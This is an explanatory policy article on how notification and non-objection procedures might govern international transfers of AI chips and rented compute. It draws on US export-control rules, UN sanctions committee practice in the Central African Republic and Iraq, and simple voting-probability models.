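# Notification and non-objection regimes for transfers of AI chips and compute

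## What is a notification and non-objection regime, and why would AI chips need one?

A notification and non-objection regime is a procedure for controlling trade in sensitive goods. Anyone planning a transfer notifies a body or group of states entitled to review it in advance, and the transfer may go ahead unless a reviewer objects before a deadline. This decision rule is called a "no-objection procedure" in United Nations documents, and UN committees have used versions of it for dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. No such regime covers AI chips. National governments approve AI chip exports under their own laws, and a committee of several states to review them has only been proposed.

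### One shipment under four rules

Suppose an American company has sold 10,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator abroad and wants to ship them in 30 days. Five countries, including the United States, care where the chips end up.

The lightest rule requires only notice. The seller tells all five states what it is shipping, to whom and to which address, and the chips leave on day 31 even if the states object. The states can use this information to protest or to monitor the site, but they have no formal way to block the shipment.

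Under non-objection the paperwork stays the same, but any of the five can stop the sale by submitting an objection, a formal refusal, before the deadline. This assumes a consensus rule, under which one objection is enough. The procedure may also allow a hold, a request for more time that pauses the deadline without refusing the sale.

When only one state must explicitly approve a sale, the system is ordinary export licensing. The seller applies to its own government for a licence for that particular export, and the sale is unlawful without it. The other four states have no formal role in the decision. If all five must explicitly approve, the seller needs five licences or one unanimous vote.

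| Rule | Nobody answers by day 30 | Four approve, one foreign state stays silent | Four approve, one foreign state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Ships | Ships | Ships |
| Notice with non-objection | Ships | Ships | Blocked |
| Approval by the exporter's state | Waits | Ships | Ships |
| Approval by all five states | Waits | Waits | Blocked |

These rules differ in what silence means and who can block a sale. Non-objection and unanimous approval both let any of the same five states block a sale, and differ only when a state doesn't reply. Under unanimous approval, a state can stop a sale by not replying, and the seller cannot tell a refusal from a backlog. Non-objection requires the state to object by a deadline, so inattention hurts the reviewing states instead of the exporter. This is hard on a state whose licensing office is too small to read a technical file in 30 days.

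The default matters more because there would be so many cases to review. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic built on rough estimates, implies that the main vendors shipped computing capacity equivalent to about 4.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 450 shipments of the imagined size, or nearly five a day. This is an upper bound on the caseload because chips that stay in their home country need no export review, but a committee that had to vote on even a fraction of these shipments would soon have a backlog.

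A presumption is the outcome a reviewing authority starts from and needs reasons to depart from, which is different from a rule about what the authority's silence means. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that licenses these exports, set two presumptions: approval for most of the destinations covered, and denial for Macau and a group of countries that includes China. Under either one, an exporter who has heard nothing has no licence. The same rule created a notice-based exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, for certain chips such as powerful processors that their makers do not design or market for data centres. AI chip controls therefore already use notification, but the notice goes to one government.

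### What the chips are and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, many times in parallel. Training a neural network consists largely of this operation. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others sell, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also counts tensor processing units like Google's and custom-built circuits, if they are fast enough.

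The American measure of "fast enough" is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that has become the standard point of comparison, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,824. Using the 8-bit speed gives nearly the same TPP, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length makes the two figures comparable. The 2023 rule controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's is more than three times that. The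 rule also controls some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, double the number used above. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a cloud vendor's guide, explains that the higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the multiplication when enough of the numbers are zero. The regulation counts only the dense figure, without the shortcut. Using the higher figure by mistake would give a TPP of 31,664, which could change the legal result. In January 2026 the United States opened case-by-case review for exports to China of some chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the H100 is below that limit only when its TPP is calculated from the dense figure.

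To add up stocks of different chips, analysts prefer a second unit, the H100-equivalent. It expresses each chip's computing capacity as a number of H100s, commonly by comparing peak dense 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The H100 was by then an older product that brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Neither unit measures memory, which can limit a chip as much as arithmetic does, so the January 2026 rule caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

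The imagined shipment of 10,000 H100s is less than a tenth of one per cent of the global stock, but it is large for a single buyer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. At that price, the shipment would cost a little over $300 million. A US licence application must state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, and the total for this shipment would be 158,240,000.

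Scher and colleagues write that frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, takes thousands of these chips. A rough calculation supports this. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 running at half its 16-bit peak would need around 256 years to do that many, while ten thousand at the same efficiency would need a little over nine days. Large models also have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, too many to fit in one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A notification regime is conceivable only because developers need so many chips, since a buyer of thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of vendors is easier to trace than a buyer of a few.

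### Moving chips and renting compute

Tracking chip shipments can miss transfers of computing capacity, because a developer does not need to own chips to use them. A developer in one country can rent time on a data centre in another, send its code and training data over a network, and download the finished model. This in effect moves computing capacity across a border without any chips passing through customs.

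Renting is a common way to get compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Those five do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports the capacity that developers rent or use in a separate count from chip ownership.

If the 10,000 chips arrive at the approved address and the operator rents them to a company that none of the five states would have accepted as a buyer, the usual safeguards against diversion (the movement of an approved item to a place, user or use that nobody approved) would not catch it. One such safeguard is post-shipment verification, a check after delivery that the goods are where and with whom they should be. The inspector would find every chip in its rack.

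One answer is to attach rental conditions to the shipment of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does so for exports to China and Macau under the case-by-case policy. Applicants must list remote users located in, or with parent companies in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The receiving facility must also limit its customers' access to the chips, both for training models and for running them. These conditions apply only when someone applies to export chips. A data centre whose chips never left their home country files no such application, so the procedure does not cover its foreign customers. Any notification regime for AI compute would have to specify whether a large rental contract counts as a transfer. If it does not, the regime would miss much of the computing done on the chips.

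### Why several states could claim a say

The chips in the imagined shipment are only partly American. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates it. Fabrication depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the leading maker is ASML, in the Netherlands. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and South Korean firms are the largest producers of this memory. Japan makes other essential chipmaking equipment. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes from this that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory and manufacturing equipment.

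Each of these is a supplier state, able to withhold supply because its firms make the chip or an essential input. Their leverage over a given sale varies. According to Voronoi's figures, American firms designed about 97% of the capacity shipped in late 2025, and Huawei, the Chinese company, supplied most of the rest. The United States can block a sale of 10,000 H100s directly, but the Netherlands has no comparable control over finished chips. It controls the machines that will make next year's chips, and using that control to stop one shipment would be slow and clumsy.

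The foreign direct product rule also extends US law to chips that no American firm designed or made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two tests for advanced computing chips. Under the product test, the chip must be of a controlled type, and it must either be the direct product of certain technology or software under US jurisdiction or come from a plant in which a "major component" is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine on a foreign production line can be enough. Under the destination test, the parties must know that the chip is going to a listed country, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in the group of countries that includes China.

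A foreign chip that meets both tests falls under the US regulations, but whether it needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. US controls also cover re-exports, which are shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the data-centre operator later sold its 10,000 H100s to a buyer in another country, the US government would claim authority over that sale too.

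The United States might want a shared procedure despite its long legal reach, partly because that reach does not guarantee other countries' cooperation. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes a delay that followed Washington's 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict lithography machines. Dutch licensing did not extend to some older models until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime. Those firms have since used the machines to make more advanced chips than they otherwise could have, by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. The article argues for a new allied regime, and its example concerns tools rather than chips, but any control that several suppliers must apply takes full effect only when the last of them applies it. A related danger is undercutting, in which one member of a regime approves a sale that another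 has refused.

If the three governments had been notifying one another of planned sales, with a right to object, Washington or Tokyo could have challenged individual deliveries during the gap. But the Netherlands would have had to accept that right first, and it guards its own decisions closely. Just Security reports that the Dutch cabinet opposes an American bill that would apply the foreign direct product rule to Dutch equipment exports, because it considers this an infringement of sovereignty. A shared procedure might be easier to accept, since every member could block the others' sales in return for letting them block its own, and the Dutch could therefore object to American sales too.

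No existing multilateral body makes decisions of this kind. The nearest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members need consensus to change their common list of controlled items, but each decides its own licence applications. China is not a member, and Russia, which is, has blocked additions to the list since 2022. A proposal in Just Security would supplement Wassenaar with a smaller group of chip-supplying states, while Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Neither has been put in place. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed in June 2026 that proposals for alternative arrangements to coordinate export controls had gained little traction, and that the existing regimes had continued to function despite their troubles.

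## How does a non-objection procedure work when the committee is divided?

UN sanctions committees already decide on individual shipments of sensitive goods under public rules. When the Security Council puts an arms embargo on a country, it usually sets up a committee that can exempt particular deliveries. The committee for Haiti, a recent example, is made up of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the ten states serving two-year terms. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) sets out the committee's procedure.

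### From request to decision

Only a state or an international organisation can ask the committee for an arms exemption, so an exporter first has to persuade its own government to file a request. The request should identify the recipient and end user, the purpose, the exact type and quantity of weapons, their manufacturer, the delivery dates and the route. It should also list the numbers on the shipping containers and the markings on each item.

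The Chair circulates the request to all members, who have five working days to object in writing. In urgent cases the Chair can set a shorter period, though usually no less than two working days. If no member objects in that time, the committee adopts the decision without having to meet or vote.

Because the committee works by consensus, one objection stops the proposal, and the rules on decision-making do not require the objecting member to give a reason. The Chair may then hold further consultations or encourage the members who disagree to talk directly. If that fails, the Chair may refer the matter to the Security Council.

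Any of the 15 members can block a shipment in the committee, but if the case is referred to the Council, only the five permanent members can be sure of blocking it again. A Council resolution passes with nine votes unless a permanent member votes against it, so the Council could overrule an elected member's objection.

### How long a hold can last

Once a member places a hold, the matter is pending, and any other member may also place one, even if it raised no objection before the first deadline. A member that has placed a hold can ask the committee to seek more information from the states concerned or from the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions.

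Under the UN Security Council's rules for Haiti, a hold can end in several ways:

- Every member with a hold lifts it, and the proposal goes through.
- A member with a hold objects, and the proposal fails.
- Six months pass from the original deadline without an objection, and the proposal counts as approved. The committee can add up to three months if it agrees that the circumstances are extraordinary.
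- The member that placed the hold leaves the committee, and its hold lapses. This can only happen to elected members.

The time limit restricts delay without weakening the veto, because a member can still object on the last day. But the member must then either object openly or let the request through. An earlier UN committee that reviewed goods for Iraq shows why drafters came to want such a limit.

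Six months is still a long time for a commercial buyer. In the imagined shipment of 10,000 H100s, the data-centre operator would lose enough computing time for about 19 training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and might well cancel the order. A member can therefore often use a hold to stop a sale without openly opposing it.

The UN Security Council committee for the sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida tries to make this harder. Its *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) have the same title as the Haiti rules but require more of a member that places a hold, which must give its reasons at once and report on its progress after three months. The Secretariat, the UN staff who support the committee, circulates a list of holds every month. If a hold concerns a proposal to add a name to the sanctions list or remove one, the committee also tells the state that submitted the proposal.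 But the same section doesn't require reasons for an objection, so a member that doesn't want to explain its motive can object outright instead of placing a hold.

A list of holds also has little effect unless somebody follows it up. In 2016 the Council's ten elected members, who chaired its sanctions committees, agreed on which correspondence the Chair would circulate and which the Secretariat would. *Administrative delineation of correspondence agreed by ten sanctions committee Chairs* (Sievers and Daws, 2016) reports that the Chair circulates exemption requests because they need action or are sensitive. Lists of holds are classed as needing no action, so the Secretariat circulates them for information.

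### Notice, silence and approval

The committee's power varies by exemption. The Haiti sanctions, for example, freeze the assets of listed people, but the UN Security Council provides different routes for releasing money.

Notification is the lightest procedure and requires no decision from the committee. If a court awarded a creditor part of the frozen funds before the sanctions began, the state concerned may release the money after notifying the committee.

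For basic expenses, such as a listed person's rent, food or legal fees, a state notifies the committee and waits five working days. It can go ahead unless the committee makes a negative decision in that time. From 1998, the United States used its own notify-and-wait rule for some computer exports.

Extraordinary expenses, meaning any outside the basic categories, need the committee's approval. So do most arms deliveries, which the committee approves through the five-day no-objection procedure. The UN Security Council sorts exemptions from its Yemen asset freeze in the same way. Court judgments require notification, basic expenses are allowed unless the committee decides against them, and extraordinary expenses need approval.

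Silence lets a transaction proceed whether the rule requires no objection or no negative decision, but the two rules can produce different results when members disagree. The Haiti committee makes all its decisions by consensus. Read literally, this includes negative decisions, so one member cannot stop a rent payment unless the other 14 agree, although one member can stop an arms delivery alone. The guidelines don't explain how the committee reaches a negative decision, so practice may differ, but the drafters of a chip regime would need to word this rule carefully. If five states could block the imagined shipment only by a joint negative decision, the exporter's own government could protect the sale by declining to join.

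### How often one objection would stop a sale

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of members and the number of objections needed. Suppose that each member objects to a given proposal with probability p, and that members decide independently. If one objection blocks, a proposal before n members passes only when all of them stay silent:

probability of passing = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, a figure chosen for illustration, each member accepts 19 proposals out of 20. The probability that a 15-member committee passes a proposal is then 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. If it reviewed 450 chip shipments a quarter, the upper bound from the earlier estimate, it would block about 240. For the committee to pass 90% of proposals, each member would have to object to no more than about one in 143.

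If it takes three objections to block, the proposal passes when nobody objects (46.3%), when exactly one member does (36.6%) or when exactly two do (13.5%), for a total of 96%. A smaller committee also makes passage more likely. With two members and one objection blocking, the proposal passes 90% of the time.

These figures describe only ordinary sales, for which a higher threshold looks better. Suppose some sales are risky, and each member notices the problem and objects in 20% of those cases.

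| Committee | Ordinary sale passes | Risky sale passes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 members, one objection blocks | 46% | 4% |
| 15 members, three objections needed | 96% | 40% |
| 5 members, one objection blocks | 77% | 33% |
| 2 members, one objection blocks | 90% | 64% |

If each of fifteen members has a veto, the committee stops nearly every risky sale but also blocks most ordinary ones. Requiring three objections to block a sale lets the ordinary sales through, but also ten times as many risky ones. Better information would help under any of these rules, because it widens the gap between how often members object to risky sales and how often they object to ordinary ones. This is a good reason to require a detailed request and to let members ask questions before they decide.

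### When members watch one another

Allies often act together rather than independently, which affects the two voting rules differently. If three of the 15 members always take the same position, the committee has only 13 separate decision-makers. Where a single objection blocks a proposal, an ordinary proposal's chance of passing then rises from 46% to 51%. Where three objections are needed, the chance falls from 96% to 93%, because the three allies can block a proposal by themselves.

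Members also differ in how often they object. Under the single-objection rule, a member that opposes a quarter of all proposals keeps the pass rate at or below 75%, however rarely the others object. The pass rate therefore depends more on the member that objects most often than on the committee's average objection rate.

A hold also gives a member something to bargain with. The member can offer to lift it if the exporter accepts a condition that could make the sale safer, such as better storage or an inspection after delivery. Bargaining across separate sales is worse, because the committee can end up clearing or blocking them without judging their risk. For example, one state might want to sell chips to a buyer that a second state distrusts, while the second has a pending sale that the first opposes. Each can hold up the other's sale. If they agree to lift both holds, both sales go through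 despite serious concerns about each, and if they don't, both stay blocked.

The opposite problem is that nobody objects because each member relies on another to do it. Objecting costs something, since it annoys the exporter and the buyer, while every opponent of the sale benefits when it fails. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n members all want to stop a sale, that each gains V if it stops, and that whoever objects pays a cost C. A member that objects gets V − C for certain. One that stays silent gets V unless all the others stay silent too. When the members cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, these two choices must be equally attractive, and this happens when the probability that none of the others objects is C/V. It follows that:

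probability that nobody objects = (C/V)^(n/(n − 1))

If the burden of objecting is a tenth of the benefit of blocking the sale, two opponents both stay silent 1% of the time, and 15 opponents all stay silent 8.5% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore makes an unwanted sale more likely to go through, the opposite of the independent model's prediction. The effect is probably weaker in a UN committee, because diplomats can talk before the deadline and the Secretariat tells members about any hold. Members can also place holds jointly and share the blame, as three did over arms for the Central African Republic.

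### Russian and Chinese arms for the Central African Republic

The Security Council imposed a general arms embargo on the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels overthrew the president and the country fell into civil war. By 2017 the European Union was training a new national army that was short of weapons. President Faustin-Archange Touadera asked Russia to supply some in October, and Russia asked the sanctions committee for an exemption. France blocked a first request in November over how the weapons would be stored, according to AFP's *US, Britain, France seek details on Russian arms to C. Africa* (2017).

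Russia's December request covered 900 pistols, 5,200 assault rifles, 140 sniper rifles, 840 machine guns, 270 rocket-propelled grenade launchers and 20 anti-aircraft guns, with millions of rounds of ammunition. The weapons were for two battalions totalling 1,300 men, or four assault rifles per man. Russia planned the first delivery for the following week.

On 13 December the United States, Britain and France asked for a hold. An American official told AFP that the United States was asking only for the weapons' serial numbers, so that it could track them into the country. The three governments took care to present the hold as less than a refusal, and a spokesperson for the British mission said it "did not oppose this request".

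The hold lasted two days, and the committee granted the exemption on 15 December. AFP's *UN gives green light on Russia arms to volatile Central African Republic* (2017) reported that Russia had promised better-guarded warehouses and staggered deliveries in response to the concerns about storage. On 26 December Russia notified the committee that it would also send 175 instructors, 170 of them civilians, for a year. Unlike the weapons, the instructors did not need the committee's approval.

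The UN panel of experts that monitored the embargo followed the weapons through 2018. Nine aircraft brought them to Bangui, the capital, between 26 January and 7 February 2018, according to *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* (Esmenjaud, De Groof and colleagues, 2018). Everyone involved had repeatedly promised to help with a detailed inspection, but none had taken place by July. The few boxes that the panel and UN mine-action staff had seen matched the list that the committee had received.

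The inspection took place in September, about seven months after the last plane landed. By then soldiers and police around the country had most of the weapons, so the inspectors could check many of them only on paper. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* (Esmenjaud, De Groof and colleagues, 2018) reports that some serial numbers on the list matched none of the delivered weapons, and that some delivered weapons were not on the list. The mismatches may have been clerical errors, but the serial numbers, the one thing the United States had asked for, were of limited use without a prompt inspection.

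AFP had described the request as arms for two battalions, but the panel found that some went to the presidential guard, the police, the gendarmerie and the justice ministry. Six Russians employed by a private security company carried exempted weapons while protecting the president, at the defence ministry's request. The committee could examine the intended recipients before delivery, but it had no comparable procedure for each later transfer.

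The second case began on 5 June 2018, when the committee received a request from the Central African Republic itself. China had offered to donate 12 armoured vehicles, four assault vehicles, about 30 machine guns, 50 pistols, 300 rockets, 500 anti-tank grenades, 725,000 rounds of ammunition, 15,000 tear gas grenades and some smaller items. The EU training mission and the UN peacekeeping mission both supported the request, according to The Defense Post's *Central African Republic seeks UN approval for China arms deliveries* (2018). Members had until 3 p.m. on 14 June to object.

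On the day of the deadline, France, Britain and the United States placed a hold. DefenceTalk reports that France was worried about some of the lethal equipment, particularly anti-aircraft weapons and ammunition. France asked for further justification before it decided. According to Shephard Media (2018), the United States saw no threat that called for such weapons. Russia's list six months earlier had included 20 anti-aircraft guns, and after the committee approved that list, AFP still counted the guns among the weapons to be shipped. The three governments may have had good reasons to treat the two requests differently, but an applicant that used the first decision to predict the second would have been wrong.

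The outcome is harder to establish. Times Aerospace's *No deal on lifting CAR arms embargo* claims that the Security Council ruled out the Chinese package and voted to extend the sanctions until 31 January 2019. But the Council held that vote in January 2018, more than four months before the request arrived. The panel's final report, which covers events up to 6 November 2018, is better evidence. In it, Esmenjaud and colleagues write that the army had received weapons from Russia, and vehicles and other non-lethal equipment from China and several Western countries, all of it exempted by the committee or notified to it. They mention no Chinese weapons. Most likely, China delivered vehicles while the lethal items remained blocked or were dropped, but the vehicles may have come under a separate notification. If this committee used the same six-month limit as the Haiti committee, the hold would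 have run until mid-December.

The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 2127 (2013)* (2018) records 19 arms embargo notifications and eight approved exemption requests for the year. It doesn't identify the requests or count those that members held up or refused, so outsiders cannot calculate how often proposals passed or check whether an objection rate of 5% per member is roughly correct.

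One of the approvals went to France, which received an exemption for 1,400 assault rifles on 26 February 2018, ten weeks after it had let the Russian request through. The timing shows how soon a member that holds up another's shipment may need that member not to object to one of its own, though the dates alone don't show that the two countries made a deal.

### Should a member have to explain a refusal?

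States under an embargo complain that committees turn down weapons they consider essential to their security without explaining why. This could lead them to stop supporting the embargo as a whole. Aid organisations have made similar complaints about civilian goods. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, reports their criticism that committees meet behind closed doors, keep no record and don't have to justify their decisions. The organisations also object to the delays, which are hard to reconcile with an emergency.

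Some evidence for this comes from the Central African Republic. Government officials complained to the panel several times that they had not heard promptly about the committee's decisions on exemption requests. Esmenjaud and colleagues accepted that such delays could distort how people saw the committee's work. During 2018 the president and most government officials again called for a complete end to the embargo, after a year of mostly asking for more flexibility. Two regional organisations, of West and Central African states, joined the call on 30 July, about six weeks after the hold on the Chinese request.

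The timing fits the complaint but doesn't prove it. Officials argued that the embargo hindered efforts to solve the country's security crisis, and they could have believed this even if the committee had explained itself politely. The panel disagreed. It found that more equipment was reaching the security forces than at any time in the previous five years, so the embargo was not preventing them from rearming.

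Defenders of the procedure usually argue that without a veto, a powerful state would not take part and might act alone. This argument would be especially strong for AI chips, because the United States can already refuse most sales on its own.

But a state can keep its veto and still give reasons, so secrecy needs a separate justification. Russia offered one in 2016, when Venezuela proposed that sanctions committees regularly circulate detailed records of their meetings. *Note by the President on the Council's subsidiary organs* (Sievers and Daws, 2016) quotes the Russian representative's warning that publication could make the committees less effective and turn sanctions into a means of political pressure. Members might also have to reveal intelligence about a buyer. The Security Council settled for encouraging committee chairs to provide brief agreed summaries and to seek the views of the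 states affected.

These are reasonable objections to publishing everything, but they are weaker against a private explanation to the applicant. The ISIL and Al-Qaida committee already requires members to explain a hold to one another. A committee and the state under embargo could also agree in advance which kinds of equipment can qualify, so that fewer requests are unexpectedly refused.

Russia could respond to the hold on its request because it knew the other members were worried about storage and serial numbers, and the hold ended in two days. It also had a seat on the committee, so it could deal with its critics directly. The Central African Republic had no seat when it applied for the Chinese weapons, and a country buying AI chips from members of a suppliers' committee would not have one either.

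## What happened when UN committees had to approve dual-use goods for Iraq and Iran?

Dual-use goods are harder to judge than the rifles for the Central African Republic, because the same pump, truck or computer can serve a hospital or an army. AI chips pose the same problem. UN bodies reviewed individual sales of dual-use goods to Iraq until 2003 and to Iran from 2016. For Iraq, a committee of diplomats built up a backlog worth billions of dollars before technical experts took over most of the work. For Iran, there were very few cases, and the problem arose when the states involved could no longer agree on whether UN sanctions were in force.

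### How contracts for Iraq piled up

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, the Security Council imposed a trade embargo through resolution 661, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The 661 Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, supervised the embargo. The Council later created the oil-for-food programme to relieve the resulting hardship. It let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian supplies. The money went into a UN-controlled escrow account, and sellers needed the committee's clearance before they could ship.

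Any committee member could place a hold on any shipment except humanitarian goods that the committee had approved in advance, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Members often cited missing technical specifications or a possible military use. UN News' *Iraq* reports that in one week of May 2001, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and placed holds on another 24 worth $238.4 million. The new holds included diesel locomotives and a single electricity contract worth $147 million. Technical specifications could not prove that a locomotive would only ever pull wheat and never tanks, so a cautious member could always find a reason to wait.

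Britain placed a small share of the holds. In November 2000, a minister told Parliament that an estimated $2.2 billion of contracts were on hold, about $0.3 billion of them at British request (Hansard, 2000). He added that Iraq's bureaucracy was reportedly delaying another $1.1 billion of goods that the committee had already approved. Iraq accused the United States and Britain of using holds to obstruct humanitarian deliveries on flimsy pretexts (Government of Iraq, *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 2001). Iraq had an interest in saying so, but it named only those two countries, and if Britain accounted for about a seventh of the value on hold, the United States probably accounted for most of the rest.

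The backlog grew from $3.7 billion in May 2001 to 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion in late June 2002, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). By that June, the Council had agreed to change the procedure.

### A list and a clock

Resolution 1409, which the Council adopted unanimously on 14 May 2002, narrowed the question reviewers had to answer. Members had been asking whether Iraq might misuse a product, which is hard to judge for almost any product. Under the new rules, technical experts first checked whether the product was on an agreed list.

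The UN Security Council's *Goods Review List* (2002), which the United States circulated, ran to about 300 pages. It had chemical, biological, missile, nuclear and conventional sections, and many entries set a measurable threshold. An engine of 300 horsepower or more, for example, could put a truck on the list. A draft that the United Nations published in November 2001 had nine categories of conventional goods, including electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The Wassenaar Arrangement uses the same categories for its own dual-use list, so the drafters could borrow from an existing export control system.

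The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) sets out the new procedure in full:

1. The exporting state or a UN agency sends an application with complete technical specifications to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN office in charge of the scheme. The office has ten working days to review and register it.
2. Experts from the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq (UNMOVIC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have ten working days to compare the goods with the list. If they take no action, the application counts as approved.
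3. Military goods are ineligible, and goods that are not on the list can go ahead. If the experts find a listed item, the applicant has ten working days to ask them to reconsider before the case goes to the 661 Committee.
4. The committee has ten working days to approve the item, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. If it takes no action, the item is approved.
5. If the committee refuses, it must explain why. The applicant has 30 working days to petition with new information, and the committee must give its final answer within five.

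If reviewers stayed silent, an application was approved within 20 working days for an unlisted product and 40 for a listed one. Questions stopped the clock, but if the supplier didn't answer them within 90 days, its application became inactive, and after another 90 days it lapsed.

The reform also split contracts, so that if one pump in a water-treatment project was on the list, the rest of the equipment could go ahead while the committee considered the pump. For listed goods, the applicant could ask the UN offices to assess for the committee both the humanitarian and economic effects of a refusal and the risk of diversion.

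One member could still obstruct a listed item, because the committee kept its decision rules and any member could ask for more information. The reform mostly reduced the number of goods a member could obstruct.

### What the experts found in the backlog

The new procedure made it possible to test the old one, because the experts now had to review contracts that members had already put on hold. The Office of the Iraq Programme first returned any contracts containing items from older weapons-monitoring lists to the applicants. It sent the rest to the experts, who had reassessed 1,860 applications worth $4.68 billion by the end of 2002.

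| Result by 31 December 2002 | Applications | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No listed item, so the UN office approved the sale | 969 | Over $1.6 billion |
| Experts still had questions | 753 | Almost $2.6 billion |
| Experts found a listed item | 119 | No separate figure |

More than half of the contracts contained nothing on the list. Members had therefore delayed 969 sales of medicines, generators, water-treatment equipment and other goods that didn't need the committee's attention under the rules they later agreed to. Some of these holds may still have been justified, because a supplier may have provided missing specifications only during the second review, or a member may have had concerns about goods that it failed to get onto the list.

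The experts had more trouble with the large contracts. Those they cleared averaged about $1.7 million, and those still in question about $3.5 million. Comparing the $5.4 billion on hold in June with the $2.6 billion in question in December therefore makes the reform look somewhat better than it was. For the supplier of a power-station component, an unanswered technical question had replaced the hold, but the goods were still not moving. The supplier could at least answer a technical question, whereas no amount of paperwork would remove a member's suspicion of Iraq.

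Across both old and new applications, the experts found listed items in only 193 cases, or 4.2% of those they reviewed. Most were heavy vehicles. The UN Security Council's report also mentions veterinary vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps, chemicals, respirators, and testing and control equipment, but it doesn't list computers separately. By the end of the year, the committee had finished with 74 of the 193 cases and had rejected 53 of those 74, or 72%. The screening thus removed most ordinary sales and left the committee with a small group that its members considered risky.

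The committee then agreed on a "fast-track" list of harmless goods. The UN office proposed 5,991 items in September 2002, and in late October the committee accepted all but 103. If an application contained only items from this list, the office could approve it without asking the weapons experts. By the end of the year it had approved 198 such applications, worth $327 million and mostly for food and health.

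The same committee handled other humanitarian applications outside the oil-for-food programme, and for these it still used its ordinary no-objection procedure. The results in 2002 were very different:

| Outcome under the no-objection procedure | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3,847 | 43% |
| Placed on hold | 831 | 9% |
| Blocked | 4,218 | 47% |

These figures partly make up for the Central African Republic committee's not publishing a count of refusals. The approval rate is close to the 46% in the earlier model, where each of 15 members objected to 5% of proposals, but this is probably a coincidence, since one or two members could have done most of the blocking. The applications totalled about $41 billion, nearly four times Iraq's oil revenue under the programme that year, so many were probably for speculative deals that would never have gone ahead. Even so, a committee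 that blocks or holds more than half of the applications it receives is a poor model for a trade that governments mostly want to allow.

### Would a list work for AI chips?

If experts could clear AI chip sales at the same rate, the upper bound of 450 shipments a quarter would leave only about 19 for a committee. But most AI chip sales look alike on paper. The experts reviewing Iraq's orders could tell a vaccine from a corrosion-resistant pump by reading the specifications, whereas a hospital and a weapons laboratory can order the same H100. A list of goods would therefore send either every H100 sale to the committee or none. Experts would also have to check the buyer and the quantity.

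The Council tried a quantity test in December 2002, when it revised the list through resolution 1454. *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (United Nations, 2002) reports that several antibiotics and atropine, a medicine that is also an antidote to nerve agents, needed review only in quantities above an established rate of consumption. Hospitals could therefore restock without involving the committee, which would still review orders large enough to suggest that an army was preparing for chemical warfare. Chip regulators could similarly let a country or buyer import a certain amount of total processing performance each year and review only what exceeds it. They would have to watch for buyers who split a large order among several companies.

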